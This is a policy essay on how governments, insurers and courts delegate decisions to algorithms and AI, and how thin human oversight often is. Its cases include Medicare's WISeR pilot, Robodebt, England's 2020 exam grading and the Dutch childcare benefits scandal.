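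Lending is the clearest example of delegation in the private sector. Upstart, an American online lending platform for banks, reported in 2025 that about nine in ten of its loans were fully automated. This extends the earlier use of credit scoring. The figure covers only loans that customers received, so it doesn't show how many rejected applications a person had reviewed.

In a survey that state insurance regulators published in 2025, 84% of health insurers also said they used AI. The War Horse notes that critics already accuse health insurers of using AI to approve or deny treatments, and Medicare, the federal programme for older people, has begun its own pilot. As with the federal inventory, the share of insurers using AI for any purpose shows little about who decides a particular claim.

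In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants argue that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of a larger group. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions for its customers. Both sides could be describing the same tool if it recommends rejecting applicants and recruiters rarely review those recommendations.

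Arbitrators settle disputes privately, usually because both sides agreed to use them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that rely only on documents. It drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it takes effect. This is the third degree of delegation. The service's main attractions are lower cost and greater speed. Distrust of human arbitrators is an unlikely motive, because both sides have to agree to use the service.

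Courts have moved more cautiously, at least officially. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting orders that contained serious errors. In each case a staff member used a chatbot, and the order went out without the court's usual review. Neither court had decided to hand any work to AI, so an inventory of officially approved systems would miss such cases.

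A better register would describe what people do with a system's results. The Dutch government has run a public algorithm register since 2022 that includes simple calculations as well as AI, and it asks public bodies to describe human involvement in each entry. That information is more useful for judging whether a decision has been delegated. But public bodies write the entries themselves, and a description of human review doesn't show how often reviewers change a system's result.

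### Which predictions fit?

The evidence bears on each rival explanation, although unevenly.

| Explanation | Recent evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak legitimacy | Albania announced an AI minister under suspicion of corruption but has kept decisions human; cautious federal officials adopt AI slowly | Fits the announcement, not the delegation |
| Cost and staff shortage | VA expanded automation as claims rose; large agencies list the most uses | Fits, with exceptions |
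| Market competition | Lenders automate small loans, but no data compare firms with many rivals and firms with few | Untested |
| Fixed rules and digital records | VA's software grants survivors' claims that pass set rules, while employees decide disability ratings | Fits well |
| Little power among those decided about | VA delegated approvals, not denials; no data show which groups lost human review first | Mostly untested |
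| Imitation | White House orders and shared products spread AI, but no record traces who copied whom | Untested |
| High stakes slow adoption | VA paused the tool that would have proposed ratings | Fits, but other causes are possible |

VA also shows that outside scrutiny can discourage delegation as well as encourage it, depending on what the critics want. Few agencies face more scrutiny, but VA's critics mainly complained that it was slow and made mistakes, not that its examiners favoured their friends. Slowness is a reason to buy software regardless of who the examiners are. When Congress addressed who should decide, it asked VA to keep people in charge.

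The way VA automated survivors' claims is even harder to reconcile with the weak-legitimacy explanation. Officials who adopt an impersonal procedure to protect themselves should want their critics to know about it, but VA let software grant claims for years and didn't mention this in its plan for Congress. Porter's argument fits Albania much better, since the government there publicised its AI minister before it had given the system any tenders to decide.

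Cost explains VA's behaviour better, but not completely. VA began automating survivors' claims in 2020, before the PACT Act brought a surge of new claims and well before the 2025 staff cuts. It also introduced Automated Decision Support while hiring thousands of people, although the cost explanation predicts that delegation slows when an agency can hire. There may have been enough new claims to require both hiring and automation. VA paused its ratings tool after losing staff, when the savings should have looked most attractive.

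The comparison within VA is probably the most informative, because the same department, with the same critics and leaders, treated two kinds of claim differently. A death certificate and a marriage record can often settle a survivor's claim, while a disability rating requires someone to judge how badly an injury limits a person. The fixed-rules explanation predicts this difference in treatment. It also predicts that the gap will narrow as language models improve. AI now reads much of the evidence, but the gap hasn't yet narrowed for the decision itself.

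However, this comparison can't show whether fixed rules or fear of blame explains the pattern, because VA delegated only the decision to grant a claim, and wrongly granting a claim causes less public anger than wrongly denying one. A better test would be how VA handles claims that plainly fail a simple rule, such as those from people who were never related to the veteran. If VA still sent every such denial to an employee, blame would be the better explanation.

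## Where is human oversight of delegated decisions thinnest?

No employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs reads a survivor's claim before the department's software grants it. Most institutions that use AI for decisions promise more human oversight, usually that a person will approve every result or at least every denial. That person could spend an hour reading the file or approve the result with a single click.

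### Six measures of oversight

| Measure | Sign of thin oversight | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that a person reviews | Staff see few results, or only one kind | A careful random sample can reveal more than a hurried look at everything |
| Time per review | Seconds or minutes for a long file | Some cases really are simple |
| Share of results that reviewers change | Close to zero | The system may be very accurate |
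| Who pays the reviewer | The reviewer's employer earns more from one answer | Audits and professional ethics may offset the incentive |
| Appeals | Few people appeal, or they can do so only late | People may accept decisions because they are right |
| Disclosure | Outsiders can't find out error rates or who checks the system | Institutions often produce the published figures themselves |

Few institutions publish figures on how people review automated decisions, so outsiders tend to get them from leaks and lawsuits. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal documents from the health insurer Cigna showing that over two months its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna responded that the system was a simple sorting tool and that patients had already received the care. The timing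 of the care affects how much harm the denials did, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to read a medical file.

Reviews and appeals can each remove some errors. Let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *q* the share that people review, and *c* the share of errors they catch in the cases they review. Let *a* be the share of the remaining wrong decisions that people appeal, and *w* the share of those appeals that succeed. If nobody overturns a correct decision, the share of all decisions that are wrong and stay wrong is:

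*e × (1 − q × c) × (1 − a × w)*

Appeals usually remove few errors because *a*, the share of wrong decisions that are appealed, is low. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials by private Medicare Advantage plans in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals at least in part. The invented example below uses similar rates: people appeal 10% of wrong decisions and win 80% of those appeals.

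| Invented office, 10,000 errors in 100,000 decisions | Errors reviewers correct | Errors appeals correct | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews half, catches 20% | 1,000 | 720 | 8,280 |
| Reviews all, catches 20% | 2,000 | 640 | 7,360 |
| Reviews half, catches 80% | 4,000 | 480 | 5,520 |

Doubling the number of reviews helps much less than improving them. But a rule that requires human sign-off sets only how often decisions are reviewed (*q*), while the quality of review (*c*) still depends on the reviewer's workload, training and employer.

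### Why sign-off often fails

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence is against this, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

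In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, none of which found that people deferred more to an algorithm's prediction than to an equivalent one from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. In the second, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because their experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

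These results are evidence against the idea that officials defer more to machines than to people. They don't show that officials catch mistakes, since someone who defers equally to software and to a colleague is a poor check on both. The selective pattern in the second experiment would also be hard to spot in an agency's records. If reviewers overturn the system mainly when its answer conflicts with a prejudice, they may still change enough answers to appear to be checking it properly.

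A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested reviewers with more expertise. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, several written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, and its diagnoses scored about 85%. The other received deliberate errors in half of its cases and scored about 73%. No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice. Still, the physicians evidently often accepted errors that they had the training and authority to reject.

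Green proposes requiring institutions to justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision, produce evidence that its proposed human review works, and submit both for public approval. A benefits office, for example, would have to test whether its examiners catch errors before relying on them to do so.

### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional, government-run version has rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), that requires this for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned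 one private technology company to each state.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A doctor sends the company a request with medical records, either directly or through Medicare's regular contractor.
2. The company uses AI or similar technology, along with its clinicians, to check the request against Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent.
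3. If the request meets the criteria, the company approves it, and the approval lasts 120 days.
4. If the company intends to deny the request, one of its clinicians must first review it and confirm that it fails the criteria.
5. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. On paper, denials are at the third degree of delegation, and a clinician must sign off on them. The guide has no similar requirement for approvals.

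The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that nobody can appeal a denial until the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. To appeal, the doctor must therefore perform the service without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If the patient cancels the procedure instead, nobody can appeal the denial because there is no claim.

### How the companies earn money

The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. For a denied request, the payment is:

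*payment = B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q*

*B* is the average Medicare spending on a visit for that service in the state. *D* is the share of claims for it that Medicare's regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. Including *D* keeps companies from earning money for savings that predate them. *Q* is 100% for a quality score of at least 85, 95% for a score from 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower.

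For example, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) puts the average price of implanted nerve stimulator services at about $17,200 in 2024. If *D* were 10%, a denial that stood would earn the company $3,870 with a good quality score and $3,483 with the worst possible one, while an approval would earn it nothing.

A company in the lowest quality band could make up the lost income with about 11% more denials that are not overturned (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). So the quality score is a weak deterrent by itself. CMS can deter companies more strongly by withholding payment altogether or removing them from the pilot.

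The company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal. It keeps the payment if the patient gives up, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. Because of the new requirement, he had to make an extra trip before he got his injection. When his clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form, he didn't go. Patients like him can drop out without anyone deciding whether their treatment was wasteful.

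Medicare has paid reviewers contingency fees before. According to DLA Piper, those earlier auditors issued denials that led to a large backlog of appeals. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews instead, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

### The government's case for the pilot

CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of US health spending. Medicare's regular contractors review only a small percentage of claims before paying them. Annual spending on skin substitutes, which treat severe wounds, grew from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and government inspectors found unusual billing and some fraud. In this respect, WISeR adds oversight, because it checks doctors whom hardly anyone was checking.

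CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several rules discourage improper denials. A clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. A company is also paid at most once per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it bears the cost of handling each resubmission. Denying good requests therefore creates unpaid work for the company, at least if doctors persist. CMS also planned to introduce an exemption from the process in July 2026 for doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% approved.

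The pilot seems to have reduced use of the services it targets. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, which compared the six pilot states with others in the first half of 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, so the pilot probably caused most of the difference. But the effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the procedures patients went without would have been wasteful.

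### What happened to requests

The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of those records. Two of the six companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

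In Ohio, the software wasn't ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until it could finish the work, because CMS had refused to postpone the start. This avoided excessive denials but left requests without any real review.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces a second set of records, more than 800 pages, that EFF published in October. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports on letters in those records in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. CMS had also received complaints that Virtix's letters were blank or incomplete, and it questioned the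 company's pattern of denials.

Missing letters weaken oversight. The letter is supposed to give detailed reasons and explain how to resubmit, request a discussion with a clinician, or appeal. A doctor who receives a blank letter has little idea what to correct. Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start, and Zyter said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

The letters also show CMS supervising its contractors within weeks, which is more than many agencies do. They don't establish how many patients missed care they needed. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The hospitals have a financial interest in the survey's results, but the long waits are consistent with CMS's own records.

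The best evidence on whether the clinicians' sign-off changes decisions comes from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed the first stage, or 58%. They were not automatically confirming the proposed denials, even though their employer earns money from denials.

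A figure that high also suggests that the first stage was poor at recognising good requests, or that many arrived with incomplete records. Neither Texas figure includes approvals after a doctor resubmits, so the final rate may be higher than 84%. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* compares the 84% rate with Medicare Advantage, where plans at least partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. But those plans review a far wider range of services, while WISeR targets services that CMS already suspected were overused.

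The companies in Texas and Washington were paid under the same formula, but the Texas company approved 84% of its requests while Virtix denied more than half, so payment alone doesn't explain how they behaved. Their software, their clinicians and the local mix of requests could all contribute to the gap. CMS could narrow down the causes by publishing, for each company, how long clinicians spend on a review and how often they overrule the software.

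KFF expects the pilot's first-year effects to be modest. About 207,500 people in the six states used the targeted services in 2024, and nationally the services made up 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' care. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the spending on these services, and CMS expects a separate payment change to cut their cost by nearly 90%. But a 2025 planning document in EFF's records lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot. Those are much more urgent than most of the current services; a patient who needs an air ambulance, for example, can't wait for a request to be resubmitted.

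### Missing safeguards in federal agencies

WISeR's problems are unusually visible because a lawsuit forced CMS to release records. For most federal AI, outsiders depend on the annual inventory, where agencies are supposed to describe the safeguards for each high-impact use, such as testing before deployment, an assessment of its effects, monitoring and a way to appeal. Brookings found that the inventory lacked some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025.

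When a field is blank, nobody outside the agency can tell whether a safeguard is missing or the agency tested the system and failed to record the test. Contractors make this harder to determine because they may hold the technical records. They were involved in 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies gave development details.

The White House gave agencies until April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place. After that, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The 2025 inventory came too early to show how many systems agencies fixed, exempted or switched off. Later in 2026, Kupor was still explaining to agencies how to tell whether a hiring tool counted as high-impact, so at least some had probably not settled which systems the deadline covered.

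An agency can also avoid the requirements by dropping the label, as agencies did for 32 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. The definition had changed from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is the principal basis for it. An agency that drops the label because its AI doesn't meet the new definition is relying on a human decision-maker to justify not documenting safeguards. If that person approves whatever the system recommends, the use has neither documented safeguards nor effective human review.

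Some officials doubt that the government can afford human oversight of AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference in Washington. Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security for a programme at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He would rather give AI agents minimal privileges, monitor the networks they use continuously, and let them do the work and report back. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human involvement. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever does it remains responsible for the consequences.

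Rojas was talking about computer networks, where software may have to act before a person could approve it, and where limits on an agent's access can contain the damage. Those limits would do little for someone whose benefit claim an AI wrongly denies, because the harm comes from the decision the system was authorised to make. Still, the argument from staff shortages applies to benefits offices too, since an agency that delegated decisions because it had lost examiners is unlikely to have enough left to check the results.

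### European and British duties of human review

European law gives people stronger rights on paper. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based "solely" on automated processing. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

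Because of the word "solely", a company might escape the rule by adding a clerk who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Like Kupor's test, the ruling depends on how people use the result rather than on the formal arrangement, but it also applies to the supplier.

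In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a cheap mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh that claim against her right to an explanation. Eric Loomis had no such right in Wisconsin, where the maker of COMPAS could withhold its method from both him and the judges.

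The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many that assess benefits, credit and job applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties come closer to regulating the quality of review, although they set no minimum time per case or target for catching errors. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

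Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, lets organisations fully automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties.

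For many decisions, then, British law accepts human review only on appeal. This is more honest than pretending that a busy clerk reviews everything, but it relies on people to appeal, and the appeal rates in American health insurance suggest that most will not.

### Why critics of officials can miss the machine

The US parole board adopted its score under legal attack, yet Congress's auditors later found numerous wrong decisions under the new guidelines. Pressure on officials can lead to a procedure that few people check, partly because critics who are good at challenging an institution may have no means of checking what its system decides.

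Critics usually find fault with officials by comparing them with one another, so delegating every case to a single system can hide errors. When some disability judges grant far more cases than others, something is clearly wrong, even if nobody knows which judges are closer to the truth. A single system produces no such gap. If it wrongly denies one claim in eight, it may do so in every office, and a critic would have to reopen individual files to find out.

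The motives for delegating also discourage oversight. An institution that wanted to save money gives up much of the saving if it pays people to review every case properly. If it wanted to look impersonal, each time an official overrides the system, critics can ask whom the official was trying to help. The easiest way to satisfy everyone is to require a human sign-off that seldom changes a decision.

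Scrutiny of an automated system seems to depend on whether it harms people who notice and can organise. Within about seven months, WISeR drew a lawsuit, a GAO ruling that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress, and a Senate vote on repeal. The pilot arose from suspicion of doctors, who lose income when a company denies their requests and have associations to complain for them. Software at the Department of Veterans Affairs granted survivors' claims for years with far less attention, because the families were receiving money.

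Human oversight is likely to be thinnest where errors are easy to miss, as with improper payments, denials that people don't appeal, and decisions in which nobody knows that AI took part. The same is likely true of systems that an agency has decided not to label high-impact, especially if a supplier holds the records.

Cost is a poor excuse for leaving such errors undiscovered. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 12% of them wrong. Independent reviewers could estimate that error rate to within about three percentage points by carefully examining 400 randomly chosen files. At $50 a file, the review would cost $20,000, or 20 cents for each decision made that year. The reviewers would correct only the errors in those 400 files, but the agency would learn whether its routine sign-off was working. Critics could also use the estimate against the agency, which may discourage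 it from commissioning a review more than the cost does.

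## When do institutions take decisions back from machines?

An agency that discovers errors in its system may keep using it. Australia's welfare agency kept raising false debts for more than four years, whereas England's exam regulator dropped a grading formula in 2020, four days after students got their results. Forecasts of delegation have to allow for both quick reversals and systems that stay in use through years of criticism.

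Nobody knows how often reversals happen, because few governments publish full lists of their automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, 31 of them already in use. Those 31 would be about 6% of the total if these governments had 500 systems in use, but only 0.3% if they had 10,000.

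*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which succeeded. This 60% success rate is probably too high even for campaigns, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it. Most delegated decisions never provoke a campaign.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 ministers cancelled school exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains how a formula then adjusted the teachers' grades:

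1. For each subject at each school, the formula predicted how many students would get each grade. It used the school's results in earlier years and adjusted them for how well the current students had done in previous exams.
2. The teachers' ranking determined which student got which of those grades.
3. If a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, the teachers' own grades counted for more.

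Suppose a school has 20 history students, and its teachers propose five A grades but the formula predicts two. The students ranked third to fifth get a B, partly because of how earlier students did.

The formula lowered teachers' grades for 39.1% of 718,276 A-level entries (about 281,000), nearly all by one grade. On 13 August students received their results, which largely determine who gets into university. The education secretary had promised that they could appeal using their mock-exam results, but Ofqual withdrew its guidance for these appeals on 15 August, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. On 17 August Ofqual let every student keep whichever grade was higher, the teachers' or the formula's.

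The teachers' grades were almost certainly too generous overall. They would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual had found no evidence that the formula introduced bias against particular groups. In a statement to a parliamentary committee, Ofqual (2020) said that the approach worked as intended but failed to win public confidence. It said a "better" algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, because students would not accept a lower grade without a chance to sit the exam.

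Accuracy therefore explains this reversal no better than it explains why parole boards adopted formulas. The case also fits Porter's argument poorly. The formula was impersonal, and 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation had supported its aims, but neither fact did much to protect officials once students saw their own grades.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different formulas and withdrew them too. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that in all four countries, people did little checking of individual results before release and relied on appeals to catch mistakes. But Scotland withdrew its formula first and the other governments could see this, so the four reversals are not independent evidence.

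### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system compared the income that recipients reported each fortnight with the yearly figure the tax office had from their employers. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply details, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

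An invented example shows how this could create a false debt. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year, then loses her job, claims the benefit and correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

| Invented case | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earned $2,000 each, no benefit | Earned $1,000 each |
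| Last 13 fortnights | Earned nothing, received $500 each | Earned $1,000 each, so entitled to only $50 |
| Benefit due for the year | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

If *n* is the number of fortnights on benefits and *Y* is the yearly income, the false debt in this example is:

*n × 0.5 × (Y ÷ 26 − 100)*

Averaging is harmless only for people whose income stays about the same all year, and few people on unemployment benefits have an income that steady. The Conversation reports that about 783,000 people were receiving the main unemployment payment at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, and that about 500,000 joined and 325,000 left during the year.

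The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Redden and colleagues point out that people had to prove they owed nothing. The first reviews went back to 2010–11, so some people would have needed five-year-old payslips.

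The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts, but the government kept it for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging during those years. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so people who appealed later might not know that anyone had won.

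A Federal Court case ended the practice. According to Victoria Legal Aid's submissions for one woman, the government admitted that it had calculated her debt only by averaging her yearly tax data evenly over the year. In November 2019 the government conceded the case and announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials did not learn why the model had given an application a high score.

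The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but software was only one cause of what followed. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their costs could lose the benefit for the whole year and owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials applied this rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

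The authority stopped using the model in 2020, after about seven years. By then, journalists, a few members of parliament and the families' lawyers had exposed the treatment of parents. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and more than 40,000 parents have since been officially recognised as victims. Johnson and colleagues list the government's payments of €30,000 per family among the few cases of financial compensation in their collection.

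In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped a different system, SyRI, which combined government data to look for possible benefit fraud. Campaigners had brought the case on privacy grounds. No court ordered the tax authority to drop the childcare model.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police used two predictive programmes, PredPol and LASER. PredPol predicted which squares, each about 150 metres wide, would have crimes, so that officers could patrol them. LASER also gave individuals points for things like gang membership, violent offences and contacts with the police. Being stopped could therefore raise a person's score and make another stop more likely.

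Redden and colleagues credit a local group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, with investigating the programmes and pressing the police department's inspector general to review them. The inspector general found a range of problems. The department suspended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020, each about a decade after it began. The police chief said PredPol ended because of the cost of the pandemic, so the campaign may not have been the only cause.

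Nobody can say how many people the programmes affected. An officer who stops someone in a map square that PredPol has marked doesn't have to mention the software, and might have stopped the person anyway.

### Two kinds of score that survived

US courts still use risk scores when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. More than 100 civil-rights and community groups opposed the scores in 2018, and in 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted them, withdrew its support. Critics have found it hard to agree on a replacement, since the old system of cash bail keeps defendants in jail if they can't pay.

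The errors are also difficult to prove. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant with a low score who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out how a harmless defendant jailed with a high score would have behaved.

Credit scores have lasted even longer. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, reported that about 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports that could make them pay more for loans. American law lets people dispute such errors and requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. People can use these rights to get their own files corrected, but the scoring system stays in place.

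Criticism of FICO's credit scores has mostly led to alternative scores, and nobody has seriously proposed that loan officers go back to judging a borrower's character. In July 2025, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, said lenders could use a competing score, VantageScore, for loans those companies buy.

### Testing the causes of reversal

| Decision | Time in use | How the harm arrived | People affected | Courts | Return to human decisions |
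|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | 4 days | All at once | Widely sympathetic, quick to organise | No ruling | Easy, as teachers had already submitted grades |
| Robodebt | Over 4 years | Spread over years | Mostly poor, often suspected of cheating | Government conceded a test case | Hard for so many files |
| Dutch childcare model | About 7 years | One family at a time | Isolated until the press took up their cause | Upheld the strict rule until 2019 | Fairly easy, as officials made the final decisions |
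| PredPol in Los Angeles | About 10 years | Gradual and hard to trace | Organised locally | No ruling | Easy |
| Pretrial risk scores | Still in use | One defendant at a time | Organised critics, little public sympathy | Generally allow them | Easy |
| Credit scores | Still in use | One borrower at a time | Scattered | Enforce a duty to give reasons | Hard |

The fastest reversal may be explained by harm that reached many people at once. Hundreds of thousands of students opened their results on the same morning, and could compare the formula's grades with the ones their teachers had given and with their classmates' results. Redden and colleagues describe a similar case in Boston, where officials used an algorithm to reschedule school buses. The new times affected parents across the city, who protested, and the schools dropped the plan. Robodebt harmed more than 400,000 people, but the letters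 they received came over several years, and each could look like one person's mistake.

Sympathy seems to matter only once the public knows about the victims. Few groups are more sympathetic than families with young children, but Dutch parents waited for years. Publicity can work very quickly. Oregon had spent four years on a tool to predict which children were at risk of maltreatment, but decided to stop about two weeks after the Associated Press published a story on it. A US senator had asked the agency about racial bias immediately after the story appeared.

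Court cases are effective but slow. Of the ten legal challenges that Redden and colleagues identified, eight succeeded. Johnson and colleagues found that abandoning a system through courts or regulators always took considerably longer than abandoning it in other ways, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they got a settlement. Organised victims with money have an advantage in court, as do the doctors' associations fighting Medicare's WISeR pilot.

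A duty to give reasons doesn't necessarily return decisions to people, and it may help a system survive. Lenders have adapted their scores to produce reasons that regulators accept, and Wisconsin's judges may use COMPAS as long as they add reasons of their own. Robodebt ended because the government had no lawful basis for the debts, which was a more basic defect than a missing explanation.

England reversed course quickly partly because exam boards already had a full set of teachers' grades to return to. But an easy return can't be enough by itself. A judge could ignore risk scores tomorrow, but the power to overrule the scores also makes them easier to defend. In the exam case, people also trusted the teachers who took over. Announcing the arrangements for 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms", which few politicians would have said of benefit investigators.

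These six cases are not enough to separate the causes reliably. The first four are famous because an institution reversed course, and the fastest had nearly every favourable condition at once. In Redden and colleagues' larger collection, officials' own doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations, more than protest (26), press investigations (24) or legal action (19). Several causes often applied to the same system.

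### Why staff cuts make a return harder

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme was to process 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the royal commission figure quoted by Self-Employed Australia. At the old rate, staff would have needed about 43 years to review them. The government could stop raising debts, but it could not have people check them all without giving up most of the planned savings.

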